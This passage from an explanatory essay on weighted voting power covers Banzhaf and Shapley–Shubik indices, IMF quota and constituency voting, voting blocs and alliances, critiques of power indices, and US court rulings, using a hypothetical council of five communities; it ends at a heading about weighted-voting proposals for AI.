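| D | 10 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 12% | 16.7% |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4% | 0% |

D loses a vote but gains power. A and D used to have 50 votes together and needed E's help, but now they have 51 and no longer need it. D is now as powerful as B, which has nearly three times as many votes, and E becomes a dummy even though it loses no votes.

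Researchers call this the *paradox of redistribution*. Fischer and Schotter proved in 1978 that no weighted voting system with at least seven members can rule it out. Two years later, Dreyer and Schotter found it in the changes that accompanied the Second Amendment to the IMF's Articles. According to Petróczy, 38 countries lost voting weight but gained power on the Banzhaf index. A government that wins a larger share of the votes could therefore end up with less power, and it would have to calculate the effect of all the changes together to find out.

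### When one director casts a whole group's votes

The Board of Governors leaves most of the IMF's work to an Executive Board. This board had 24 directors when Leech studied it and now has 25, according to The Rio Times' *Egypt Awaits IMF Board Vote on US$2.3B* (2026). In 1999, the five countries with the largest quotas each appointed a director, and China, Russia and Saudi Arabia each elected one alone. The other members formed groups, called *constituencies*, that each elected a director.

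A director must cast the votes of all the countries in the group as a single block. If one country has more than half of the group's votes, it can choose the director alone, and the others' votes then add to its own. Leech notes that members negotiate the groups informally and that some countries, including Belgium, Brazil, India, Italy and the Netherlands, have supplied directors almost continuously since 1946. Leech and Leech (2006) criticise the system for giving Belgium and the Netherlands too much influence.

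The council of five would face the same problem if C, D and E shared a delegate. C has 20 of their 35 votes, so it could choose the delegate alone. The council would then have three delegates, with 40, 25 and 35 votes, and any two could pass an instruction. C's chance of deciding the outcome would rise from 31% to 50%, while D's and E's would fall to zero.

In a group without such a dominant member, a country's influence depends on both its power within the group and the director's power on the board, much like a citizen's influence in a two-tier vote. In 2008, Aleskerov and colleagues multiplied the two, and also accounted for which countries were likely to cooperate because of regional and economic ties. By their measure, the constituency led by the Netherlands was more powerful than the United States at the 85% threshold. The result depends on their assumptions about who cooperates with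 whom, but it shows how much power a country can gain by leading a group.

The Executive Board also chooses the IMF's managing director, and may have more than two candidates to choose from. Mayer and Napel (2020) simulated a choice among three candidates. The United States did best when the candidate with the most votes won in a single round, while the other directors did better with a run-off or a series of votes between pairs of candidates. The choice of procedure can therefore shift power even if each member's votes stay the same.

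### The quota increase of 2023

In December 2023, the Board of Governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, which would raise the total from about 476 billion SDRs to 715 billion. Petróczy writes that the increase took effect at the end of 2024, but the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) shows that it still needed members' consent in October 2025. This doesn't affect her figures, because raising every quota by the same percentage would leave each country's voting share unchanged.

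After the governors' vote, members with at least 85% of the quotas had to consent in writing before any increase could take effect. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had done so, including China, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, India, Russia and Brazil. The remaining 59 members had 27.22%, including about 17.4% held by the United States. Even if the other 58 all consented, the total would reach only 82.6%. Three of them, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, could not consent at that stage.

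Consent depends on quotas, not votes, so basic votes do not count. This makes the United States' position slightly stronger than in an ordinary 85% vote, because its share is 2.4 points, rather than 1.5, above the 15% it must exceed to block a decision.

The plan also included a reduction in the New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of credit lines through which 40 countries and institutions lend to the IMF. The reduction required consent from lenders with 90% of the credit. By the same date, 38 of the 40 had agreed, but they provided only 83.90% of the credit. The United States was one of the two that had not.

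The American governor must have supported the increase in 2023, since a change in quotas needs 85% of the votes. The delay comes from Congress, which has to approve the United States' consent. A country can therefore block a change without voting against it, even when its own government says it supports the change. *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in April 2026 that the United States remained committed to a strong IMF funded by quotas. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would agree.

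The original deadline for consent was 15 November 2024. The IMF has extended it four times, by six months each time. The latest extension, approved on 8 May 2026, moved the deadline to 15 November 2026. A month before that date, Bessent said that the administration was still working to secure congressional approval and that the IMF already had sufficient resources, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

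Extending the deadline requires only a majority of the votes cast on the Executive Board. A majority can therefore keep the proposal open indefinitely but cannot put it into effect. In the meantime, the IMF has relied on loans from individual countries. By October 2025, creditors with 86% of these commitments had agreed to extend them, and the missing extensions had reduced the IMF's lending capacity by only about 2%. This probably makes the delay easier to tolerate, including for Congress.

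### The 2010 reform and the next dispute over votes

An earlier quota reform was delayed even longer. The IMF's members agreed on it in 2010, but it took effect only in 2016, after Congress had approved it. In December 2015, the IMF was still proposing another six-month extension. Petróczy describes this reform as a major step towards giving emerging economies a larger role, but it still left the United States with more than 15% of the votes. The reform moved votes to other countries, whereas the 2023 increase, which Congress has also delayed, would move none, so a threat to the American share of the votes cannot explain both delays.

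Members disagree about whether the next quota review, the seventeenth, should redistribute votes. Brazil wants it to, and in October 2025 its then finance minister, Fernando Haddad, called for concrete progress. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) attributes the lack of progress to powerful countries that do not want to give up votes, and notes that Japan still has a slightly larger share than China. Bessent said in October 2026 that any redistribution should reflect members' positions in the world economy and follow a new quota formula. China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, also called that month for a review of the formula, with firm deadlines, according to *Прагът от 15 процента*, an opinionated article on the Bulgarian website Pogled.info.

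People who agree that the formula should change may still disagree on what should replace it. Pogled.info argues that the United States would lose its veto if quotas followed economic size, because it has 14.83% of world output compared with China's 19.61%. These figures adjust for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates, the American share is about a quarter, so a formula based on economic size could end the veto or strengthen it, depending on how it measured output.

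New quotas will need 85% of the votes, whichever formula the members prefer. The United States would lose its veto if its share fell by 1.5 points, but the others cannot reduce its share without its agreement. Community A could protect itself in the same way if the council of five treated a change in weights as an amendment. If A's share of the population fell from 40% to 30%, the other communities would have only 60 of the 67 votes needed to update the weights, so A could keep its 40 votes and its veto.

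## What happens to power when communities vote as a bloc?

Communities can also shift power by agreeing to vote together, even if the threshold and each community's number of votes stay the same. A *bloc* is a group of members who always cast all their votes the same way. In the council of five, A, B, C, D and E have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 votes, and an instruction needs 51. So far, each delegate has decided alone.

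### C and D vote as one

Suppose C and D form a bloc with 30 votes. Any two of A, B and the bloc can then pass an instruction. E becomes a dummy, because the others can no longer reach a total between 46 and 50, where E's 5 votes would decide the outcome. A, B and the bloc each have a third of the power.

Before the merger, A's Banzhaf index was 44%, B's was 20%, and C and D had 32% between them. C and D therefore gain only 1.3 percentage points together, while A loses 10.7 and B gains 13.3 without doing anything. A could previously win with C alone, or with D and E. B could pass an instruction against A's wishes only if both C and D supported it. Now C and D always vote together, so B has one bloc to persuade instead of two communities.

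C's absolute Banzhaf measure was 5/16 and D's was 3/16. The bloc's is 1/2, exactly their sum. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) note in *Annexations and Alliances* that this is true whenever two members merge. Some groups of other communities, such as B and E, lose alone but would win with both C and D. If C joins such a group first and D second, one of them completes the majority, and the same is true if D joins first. Each such group therefore gives C and D two swings between them, out of 16 possible cases, and gives the bloc one swing out of 8, which is the same fraction.

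The rule fails for three or more members. B, C and D together have 13 of the 16 swings when they vote separately, but as a bloc they have 55 votes and decide every vote.

### When does a member gain by joining?

C and D cannot divide the bloc's influence as they would divide money. If C bought D's votes outright, it would have all of the influence and D would have none. If they join as partners, they need an internal rule that settles how the bloc votes when they disagree. Felsenthal and Machover call a bloc with such a rule an *alliance*, and they prove a simple formula for it:

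member's influence = chance of deciding the bloc's vote × bloc's chance of deciding the council's vote

Suppose the bloc votes yes only if both C and D agree. Each then decides the bloc's vote half the time, so each has an influence of ½ × ½, or 25%. This raises D's influence but lowers C's. No other rule would make both more powerful, since Felsenthal and Machover prove that a two-member alliance never can. At best, both members keep the power they had, and only if they started with equal power or one of them was a dummy.

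When three communities vote as a bloc, all three can gain power. The table shows each community's chance of deciding an instruction under several alliances, calculated by counting all the coalitions.

| Alliance and internal rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| C and D, both must agree | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| B, C and E, any two decide | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
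| B, C and D, any two decide | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A, D and E, A needs D or E to vote yes | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

In each of the last three alliances, every member has more influence than before. No other group of three can achieve this, whatever rule it adopts. An alliance helps its members because a community that wins the internal vote also gets the votes of any partner that disagreed. A member must sometimes vote against its own wishes, but with three members and majority rule, the gain can outweigh this drawback for all of them.

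If B, C and D form an alliance, A becomes a dummy despite having 40% of the votes. Weights and thresholds therefore can't guarantee that a large community has any influence.

Looking only at shares of power can make a useful alliance seem pointless. In the 1990s, Jan-Erik Lane and Reinert Mæland calculated that if Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece voted as a bloc in the EU Council, their combined Banzhaf index would fall from 32.2% to 24.7%. Two critics of power indices, Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, asked why governments would choose to lose power. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the four governments would not lose any. If the bloc voted as any three of its members wished, each member would have a 13.3% chance of deciding the Council's vote, compared with 11.3% for Italy, the most powerful of the four, when voting alone.

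An alliance may explain why Luxembourg accepted a worthless vote in 1958. Felsenthal and Machover (2006), in *Further Reflections on the Expediency and Stability of Alliances*, credit the political scientist Simon Hix with suggesting that the Benelux countries informally agreed to vote together. If all three voted as the majority of them preferred, Luxembourg's chance of deciding a vote would rise from zero to 3/16, while Belgium and the Netherlands would keep the 3/16 they already had. France, Germany and Italy would also gain, from 5/16 to 6/16 each. This is a conjecture, and the governments may not have noticed that Luxembourg's vote was worthless.

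### Control through an ally's votes

A bloc's internal voting rule can matter more than the alliance. Suppose A, D and E agree to follow the weighted majority among themselves. Together they have 55 votes, enough to decide every council vote, and A's 40 always decide how the bloc votes. A therefore becomes a dictator with 40% of the council's votes. D and E give up all their influence, so they would need some other reason to agree, such as money, protection or fear of A.

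If A's delegate follows a majority vote of A's citizens, the pact lets just over half of A's people, or just over 20% of the population of all five communities, decide every instruction. A minority of citizens can sometimes win without a pact too, since narrow majorities in B, C and D can pass an instruction with only 27.5% of the total population. But those majorities have to form again for each instruction, whereas under the pact A always decides.

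Researchers call a vote with several levels like this a *hierarchical voting game*. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024) examines the same shortcut used for two-tier votes, multiplying together the voting power at each level. It applies the shortcut to Slovenia's National Council, where checking every combination of the country's two million voters directly would be impossible. Citizens elect local councillors, who choose national councillors, who vote on laws. A voter in the town of Velenje has a 0.80% chance of deciding the local vote, a local councillor there has a 14.0% chance of deciding who becomes national councillor, and a national councillor has a 12.5% chance of deciding a vote on a law. Multiplying these gives the Velenje voter about a 1 in 7,200 chance of deciding a vote on a law, roughly three times the chance of a voter in the capital,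 Ljubljana.

Randolph and colleagues show that the shortcut relies on every vote being *balanced*, meaning that whenever one side has too few votes to win, the other has enough. A supermajority rule or a pact that requires unanimity breaks this condition because both sides can fall short.

The pact between C and D shows how large the error can be. An amendment needs 67 votes, so A, B and E can pass one with their 70 if the bloc votes no. If the bloc voted yes half the time, E would decide an amendment in 2 cases out of 16. But the bloc votes yes only when both C and D agree, which happens in a quarter of cases. It votes no in the other three quarters, so E's vote is needed more often. E actually decides in 3 cases out of 16, which is 50% more.

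Randolph and colleagues correct the calculation by counting how many combinations of voters make each group vote yes or no. They describe the need for balance as previously undocumented, but Felsenthal and Machover warned in 2000 that outsiders' power changes when a bloc doesn't vote yes exactly half the time.

### Indices for councils with standing alliances

Another approach builds known alliances, called *a priori unions*, into the index. These alliances can reflect family, political or economic ties (*On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, 2024). In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley–Shubik index to include them, and a few years later he did the same for the Banzhaf index. *Necessary players and values* (2024) counts the resulting *Owen value* and *Banzhaf–Owen value* among the most important measures of their kind.

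The Owen value is based on a random ordering of the blocs and a random ordering of the members within each bloc. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes other blocs as joining "all or nothing", while the members of one's own bloc join one at a time. The Banzhaf–Owen value uses coin tosses instead of orderings, one for each other bloc and one for each partner in the member's own bloc. The table shows both values for instructions when C and D are allies.

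| Community | Absolute Banzhaf measure, no alliance | Banzhaf–Owen value, C and D allied | Shapley–Shubik index, no alliance | Owen value, C and D allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68.8% | 50% | 45% | 33.3% |
| B | 31.3% | 50% | 20% | 33.3% |
| C | 31.3% | 31.3% | 20% | 20.8% |
| D | 18.8% | 18.8% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| E | 6.3% | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |

By the Owen value, C and D both gain slightly, so the alliance is worthwhile if the council is dividing a prize. By the Banzhaf–Owen value, neither gains nor loses, even though C does lose influence if the pact requires both to agree. The Banzhaf–Owen value misses this loss because it treats C and D as separate voters when measuring their own power and as a single voter only when measuring everyone else's. It therefore suits loose alliances whose members might still vote differently, while Felsenthal and Machover's formula suits binding ones.

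Newer indices make other assumptions about which coalitions form. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) assumes that only winning coalitions with the fewest possible members form, first among the alliances and then within them, and that their members share power equally. Petróczy reports that Alonso-Meijide and Bowles applied indices of this kind to the IMF's Executive Board in 2005 and found that allowing for alliances significantly changed the results.

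### A small bloc among many independent voters

A bloc with far fewer than half the votes can usually win if the other voters are numerous and independent. Penrose calculated the size it needs in his 1946 article. Suppose *n* people each vote by coin toss in a simple majority vote, joined by a *resolute* bloc, whose members all vote the same way. The difference between the coin-tossers' yes and no votes averages zero, with a standard deviation of √*n*. A bloc of √*n* members loses only if the others go against it by more than one standard deviation, so it wins about 84% of the time. A bloc of 2√*n* members wins about 98%.

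Among 10,000 independent voters, a bloc of 100 would therefore get its way 84% of the time, and a bloc of 200 would do so 98% of the time. Among a million voters, blocs of 1,000 and 2,000 would have the same success rates. In the council of five, A needs 40% of the votes to get its way 84% of the time.

This result depends on the other voters' opinions cancelling out. If support among the 10,000 is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 70%, their margin can be as large as 4,000 votes. The bloc of 100 then wins only about 51% of the time, hardly better than chance, and it would need about 2,700 members to win 84%. A second bloc on the opposite side would also weaken the first. And no small bloc can pass a proposal that needs two-thirds of the votes when the others are evenly divided. Like-minded communities are therefore much harder for a small bloc to control than one would expect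 from Penrose's figures, except on questions on which their citizens are indifferent or evenly split.

*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) finds that, in an electorate of *n* voters, the best size for a bloc formed to increase its members' own power is about 1.4√*n*. A larger bloc wins more often, but each member has less say over its position. Among 10,000 voters, the best size is about 140. If the bloc follows its internal majority, each member has about a 5.6% chance of deciding the overall result, compared with 0.8% for a voter in an electorate with no blocs.

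Other voters then have a reason to form blocs too. If all 10,000 voters form blocs of this size, each voter's chance falls to about 0.64%, which is worse than if nobody had formed one. Gelman compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Unusually, the selfish choice here is to cooperate with others in a bloc. When he lets voters' preferences differ, blocs form only if the voters are roughly balanced politically.

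### Regional blocs at the IMF

Strand and Rapkin (2005), in *Regionalizing Multilateralism*, asked what would happen if countries formed regional blocs on the IMF's Executive Board, whose existing constituencies don't always follow regional lines. They assumed that countries in the same region would want similar things, and measured the power of several possible blocs under a simple majority.

The United States had the most power in almost every case. A European bloc could dominate it, but not if the United States formed an Asia-Pacific bloc in response. Japan, China and other Asian countries could not form a bloc more powerful than the United States. According to Petróczy, they could match American power only by joining a broader group such as APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, which the United States belongs to and would dominate.

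A powerful European bloc would not necessarily make each European country more powerful. If the bloc's members voted in proportion to their IMF quotas, the largest few might decide most of its positions, and a small country could lose what influence it had. Strand and Rapkin's results therefore indicate which blocs the United States should worry about, but not which countries would want to join them.

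### What holds a bloc together?

An alliance that benefits all its members may still break up if some of them can do better elsewhere. Gelman conjectured that voters who keep joining and leaving blocs to gain power will never settle into a stable pattern. Felsenthal and Machover found exceptions in councils where every member has one vote. The table shows their results for a nine-member council that decides by simple majority, when the alliance's members have equal power within it.

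| Members in the alliance | Each member's chance of deciding the vote | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.1% | Outsiders form a rival alliance |
| 4 | 35.2% | Outsiders form a rival alliance |
| 5 | 37.5% | Stable |
| 6 or 7 | 31.3% | Five members expel the rest |

An alliance of five is just large enough to control the council, so the other four cannot stop it. Three of the five might be tempted to secretly form their own bloc within the alliance, which would raise each one's chance of casting the deciding vote to 50%. Any two of those three could then control the council of nine. Felsenthal and Machover argue that fear of retaliation would prevent this, because the two members left out would dissolve the alliance and might form a new one with the outsiders.

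Unequal votes make stability harder to achieve. In the council of five, B, C and D each do better together than in any other alliance in the earlier table. But A, now a dummy, could offer B a new pact with E in which the bloc votes yes whenever B and at least one of its partners are in favour. B's chance of deciding an instruction would rise from 50% to 75%, and A's and E's would rise from zero to 25%. C and D would become dummies, which would give them a strong reason to make a counter-offer.

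Higher thresholds change these incentives because an alliance can also help outsiders. Suppose five members have one vote each and four must agree. Each has a 25% chance of deciding the result. If three of them agree to follow the majority among themselves, their chances rise to 37.5% each, while the two outsiders still have 25% each. A proposal can then pass with only three supporters, two in the alliance and one outside it, because the third ally must vote yes against its wishes. The number of combinations of members' preferences that pass a proposal doubles from 6 to 12 out of 32. A high threshold for amendments therefore gives less protection when communities have promised their votes to an alliance.

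A promise to vote together matters only when the members disagree. If B, C and D each decide by coin toss, they disagree on about three-quarters of instructions, and each is outvoted on about a quarter of all instructions. When B is outvoted but A agrees with it, B can change the council's decision by breaking the pact. B then has to weigh an immediate win against losing the alliance. The temptation is smaller if a single delegate casts all the bloc's votes, as in IMF constituencies, because B cannot vote separately.

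Voting power may not be the main reason blocs form. Felsenthal and Machover re-examined 77 alliances of parties that formed governments. In 51, the largest party could decide everything alone, and in another 19, at least one party lost power or became a dummy by joining. Only seven left every member with at least as much power as it had outside. The parties presumably wanted ministries or policies instead. Felsenthal and Machover think voting power may matter more in international organisations, where nobody has to form an alliance, but such alliances are often tacit and so hard to study.

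Communities in an alliance could also put their promises in a treaty. If the common rules required the enforcer to uphold treaties between communities, it would have to penalise B for breaking the treaty, and would therefore be holding together the bloc that commands it.

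## Do voting power indices describe real influence?

The Banzhaf index counts every combination of yes and no votes equally, and the Shapley–Shubik index counts every ordering of the members equally. Critics object that real members have preferences, allies and enemies, so some coalitions are common and others never form. Two communities that share a river may want the same things and vote together without a treaty, while two old enemies may never agree. Critics also argue that the person who drafts a proposal can have more influence than the people who vote on it.

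### Coalitions that never form

Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, imagine a council of seven governments with one vote each, in which five must agree. Because the votes are equal, any standard index gives each government a seventh of the power. But suppose the governments are ordered by how much European integration they want, from government 1, which wants the least, to government 7, which wants the most. Governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 could then never be the only supporters of a proposal. If 4 and 6 both prefer a change to the existing policy, 5 also prefers it, and nobody can stop 5 from voting for it.

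There are 21 ways to choose five governments out of seven, but only three leave no gap in the line: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three, 2 and 6 belong to two, and 1 and 7 belong to one. Garrett and Tsebelis use these counts to assign 20% of the power to each of the three central governments and 6.7% to each of the two at the ends. They conclude that power indices overestimate the power of governments with extreme positions, such as the United Kingdom at the time, and underestimate that of governments near the centre, such as the Benelux countries.

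Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, find errors in this calculation. The Banzhaf index covers all 128 ways in which seven governments can vote, not only the 21 that produce exactly five supporters. Also, if the supporters must be next to each other on the line, so must the opponents. Each government votes for whichever it prefers, the proposal or the existing policy, so some point on the line separates those voting yes from those voting no. Governments 2 to 6 therefore could not be the only supporters, because 1 and 7 are at opposite ends and would not both be opposed. That leaves only the coalitions 1 to 5 and 3 to 7, in which the deciding governments are 5 and 3, the least enthusiastic member of each.

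The correction changes the shares, but a member's position can still matter more than its votes. Suppose the council of five disagrees about how often the enforcer should inspect arms depots. A wants 10 inspections a year, B wants 20, C 30, D 40 and E 50. A needs B's support to reduce the number, and together they have 65 votes, more than the 51 required. C, D and E have only 35 votes, so they also need B to increase it. B therefore decides every instruction on the subject and A decides none, although A's Banzhaf index is 44% and B's is 20%. If A and B exchanged positions, A would decide them all.

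### Judging a rule without knowing its members' wishes

Felsenthal and Machover's main reply is that the indices are meant to judge a voting rule, which they compare to an empty shell, before anyone knows what the members will want. Governments and their alliances change, and Britain and Spain may be far apart on fishing but close on another issue. Measuring how much power a government has today requires information about preferences, but it also requires the original measure as a benchmark, to separate the power that comes from the rules from the power that comes from circumstances.

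Garrett and Tsebelis consider European alliances more stable than this. They argue that some pairs of governments are more likely than others to side with each other, and point to the United Kingdom's long isolation over national sovereignty and the recurring disputes between the richer north and the poorer south. When Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, Garrett and Tsebelis expected them to strengthen Germany's influence and weaken Britain's, even though the two countries had the same number of votes.

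Some evidence supports Felsenthal and Machover. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) built three versions of the Banzhaf index using empirical information about the EU Council. The averages of these versions moved towards the ordinary Banzhaf index, so Pajala and Widgrén infer that the member states have no dominant order across issues. But an average can hide a state's regular defeats on the subject it cares about most.

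Ignorance is also harder to model than it seems, because knowing nothing about the members doesn't determine which possibilities to treat as equally likely. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, a reply to defenders of the indices, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object to treating all possible "states of the world" as equally likely, because the results depend on how one divides those states. For example, A has 42.9% of the power over amendments under the index that treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but 53.3% under the one that treats every level of support as equally likely.

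In *The Voting Power Approach* (2003), the economist Max Albert called the whole approach "measurement without theory". This is a serious objection to using an index to predict votes, because treating votes as coin tosses does not explain why governments vote as they do. It matters less if the aim is to compare voting rules under a stated assumption. For communities of like-minded people, though, even this use is open to doubt. A government's policies may change at the next election, but a community founded on a religion or a way of life will probably want much the same things for decades. Its founders might therefore know a good deal about future disputes before they agree to a voting rule.

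### The power to draft proposals

The second objection concerns procedure. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argue that no index can account for *agenda-setting power*, which they define in their earlier article as the ability to make proposals that are difficult to amend.

The example uses the same seven governments, spaced evenly along the line. The existing policy is government 1's preferred one, and the European Commission wants more integration than any government does. Under the EU's *consultation procedure*, the Commission drafts a law, which the Council can pass by a qualified majority but can amend only unanimously. The Commission needs the votes of governments 3 to 7. Government 3 is the hardest of these to persuade, but the existing policy is two steps from its position, so it will accept any policy closer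 than that. The Commission therefore proposes a policy just short of what government 5 wants, and government 3 votes for it. Government 3 casts the deciding vote, but the result is almost two steps from what it prefers.

A dispute over car exhausts in 1989 followed this pattern. The Council had agreed on weaker standards for small cars than the European Parliament wanted. Under the procedure then in use, Parliament could reject the Council's text, and only a unanimous Council could overrule it. Parliament threatened to reject the text unless the Commission accepted stricter standards. When the Commission gave way, the Council could pass the stricter text by a qualified majority, amend it unanimously, or let the law fail. It could not amend the text because at least three governments agreed with Parliament, and without a law the car industry would not have known which standards to follow,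 so a reluctant majority passed the stricter version.

Drafting would matter just as much in the council of five. Suppose the enforcer now makes 10 inspections a year, as A prefers, and the other delegates can only accept or reject a proposal. If B drafts it, B can propose 20 and win with C, D and E. If E drafts it, E can propose 29, which B will accept because 29 is slightly closer to 20 than 10 is. If only A may draft proposals, the number stays at 10. Each delegate has the same number of votes in all three cases. The council would face a similar problem if the delegates lacked the expertise to draft the enforcer's instructions and asked the enforcer to do it.

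Felsenthal and Machover reply that the distribution of power within the Council is worth measuring even if other institutions have a say. They add that one can combine several voting bodies into a *composite game*, in which a proposal needs the support of each. A composite game captures the Commission's power to withhold a proposal, but not its freedom to choose which proposal to make.

### Adding a drafter to the model

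Napel and Widgrén (2011), in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, tested how much this freedom changes the results. They simulated the consultation procedure a billion times with 27 member states, placing the governments and the existing policy at random on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time, they worked out what the Commission would propose, given what the Council would accept. A government had power if a small change in its own position would have changed the outcome.

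Napel and Widgrén then compared each state's share of this strategic power with its Shapley–Shubik index. The table shows the largest difference for any state, as a percentage of that state's index.

| Commission's position | Nice rules | Lisbon rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random and independent of the governments | 7.8% | 0.7% |
| At the median of the governments' positions | 0.4% | 62.7% |

The standard index is a good approximation in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Malta's share falls from 0.75% to 0.28%, while Germany's rises from 15.5% to 17.7%. Under the Lisbon rules, a small state is most often pivotal as the fifteenth supporter, so its position tends to be near the middle of the scale. A Commission that is also near the middle can then often get exactly the policy it wants, in which case the small state's position makes no difference. Large states are more often pivotal because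 of the population requirement. Their positions are then further from the middle, so the Commission has to compromise with them.

The close match with the Shapley–Shubik index is less surprising because the model, like the index, makes every order of the governments along the scale equally likely. The Banzhaf index matches less closely. Under the Lisbon rules with an independent Commission, Germany's strategic share is about 35% higher than its Banzhaf index and Malta's is about 52% lower. Napel and Widgrén also assume that policy has only one dimension, that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and that governments do not trade favours. Their results therefore answer part of the objection about procedure, but not the objection that some governments are permanently isolated.

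Felsenthal and Machover, by contrast, examined a measure that other researchers had based on how close outcomes come to each member's wishes. They found that it is a constant multiple of the absolute Banzhaf measure if proposals and preferences are random, independent and spread evenly over a perfectly symmetrical space, such as a circle. No position on a circle is central, so no member has the advantage that B has in the dispute over inspections.

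Even where the shares agree, the standard measures can mismeasure how much power the Council has. The Lisbon rules raised every state's absolute Banzhaf measure by making laws easier to pass. But in Napel and Widgrén's model with a Commission at the median, the probability that the result depends on any government's position falls from 35% to 25%, while the probability that it depends on the Commission's position rises from 20% to 46%. With a lower threshold, the drafter needs fewer supporters and so has more freedom. If the council of five made instructions easier to pass, whoever drafted them might gain more than any community.

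### How well have the indices been tested?

Few studies compare an index with independent evidence of influence. Leech's study of British companies, which favoured the Banzhaf index, relied on accepted views about who controls a company. The study is therefore better evidence about which index suits companies with one large shareholder and many small ones than about whether council members vote independently.

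According to Petróczy, Aleskerov and colleagues followed their 2008 indices with a 2010 model of the IMF that uses trade between countries to estimate their willingness to cooperate. They applied it to thresholds of a simple majority, 70% and 85%. The higher the threshold, the more these preferences affected countries' power, especially that of smaller countries. One likely reason is that fewer coalitions can win at a high threshold, so it matters more which of them are likely to form.

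Trade is only a rough guide to political agreement, since rivals also trade. These indices show that the coin-toss assumption can matter a great deal, but not that the alternative is more accurate. Testing that would require comparing both with actual decisions and with what each member wanted beforehand.

### What unanimous votes reveal

The EU Council's voting records are one possible test, and they show that ministers do not vote as the coin-toss model assumes. Ministers pass most laws without recorded opposition, even when a qualified majority would be enough. Published counts since the mid-1990s generally put the unanimous share between two-thirds and four-fifths, depending on the period and how researchers treat abstentions. If the 27 governments voted by coin toss under the Lisbon rules, only about one in 18 million successful proposals would be unanimous.

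Voting power can still matter when votes are unanimous, because most of the bargaining takes place before the vote. Suppose E proposes 29 inspections a year and B, C and D agree. A knows that it will lose and may vote yes to avoid looking isolated. If the same four communities then want to amend the enforcer's rules, they need A's support. They rewrite the amendment until A accepts it, and all five vote yes. Both votes can be unanimous, even though A had no influence over the first proposal and a great deal over the second.

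A unanimous vote can also mean that everyone wanted the same thing from the start. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what each government wanted before the negotiations and how much the proposal changed. A yes vote is poor evidence that a government was satisfied. For example, the majority that passed the stricter exhaust standards did so reluctantly.

### Weighted votes in court

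American judges had to decide whether voting power was a sound basis for constitutional rights. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), New York's highest court considered two county boards whose members had different numbers of votes. It held that a representative's share of the power to affect legislation by voting, rather than by persuading colleagues, must roughly match the share of the population he represents. Allocating votes in proportion to population did not prove that a plan met this standard, so counties had to support their plans with computer analyses of how often each member could cast the deciding vote.

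The court considered only the mathematical possibilities, not parties or alliances. Its standard also differs from Penrose's because it makes a representative's power proportional to population rather than to the square root of population.

The US Supreme Court, by contrast, refused to rely on the Banzhaf index in *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989). New York City's Board of Estimate had three members elected by the whole city, with two votes each, and five borough presidents with one vote each, although Brooklyn had more than six times as many people as Staten Island. The city argued that the index showed a much smaller inequality than a comparison of populations did. The Court called the method theoretical, as it had in 1971, because the method ignored party loyalty, race, voting habits and how the board worked in practice.

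The justices also argued that an equal vote has value in itself, whether or not it is likely to change the result. A citizen gets less than her fair share of representation if her district elects one representative and a district half its size also elects one. They accepted that comparing district populations might be an imperfect test of fair representation. But they thought that measuring how a legislature actually works would be a difficult and constantly changing task, and they did not think a formula could do it.

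The ruling weakened the position of Nassau County, whose board had used the Banzhaf index to help adjust its weights since the 1960s. In 1993 a federal judge, Arthur Spatt, struck down the board's weighted voting because it violated the principle of one person, one vote and failed to represent the county's minority population. More than a year later, the supervisors still had not agreed on a replacement, and Spatt warned that he would impose one. They then created a 19-district legislature, which first met in January 1996.

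The New York court asked whether representatives had fair chances of deciding votes on the board, while the Supreme Court asked whether citizens had an equal say in electing representatives. Neither ruling settles whether the Banzhaf index measures influence accurately, but *Morris* suggests that people may not accept a calculation based on coin tosses as proof that they have an equal voice.

### Findings that need no assumption about behaviour

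The objections about preferences apply to percentages of power, but not to findings that a member is a dummy, a veto player or a dictator, because those depend only on which coalitions can win. North Hempstead's 21 votes on the original Nassau board could never have changed a result, whatever the supervisors wanted and however loyal they were to their parties. In the council of five, A can block any amendment even if the other four communities always agree with each other.

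These findings are only about votes. A dummy may still influence decisions by drafting proposals or persuading others. Even a member that is not a dummy may never have a swing in practice. For example, E would never have one if A and B always voted the same way.

Estimating how often a member will decide the outcome requires a model of how the others vote. The coin-toss model is a reasonable starting point for comparing rules when nobody knows which issues will arise or who will take which side. If the founders already expect lasting alliances, they can recalculate the percentages with those alliances included and with different assumptions about who drafts the proposals. A claim that A has 44% of the power over instructions is incomplete without the assumption behind it, but anyone can verify A's veto over amendments by adding up the other communities' votes.

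## Who would hold control under weighted-voting proposals for AI?

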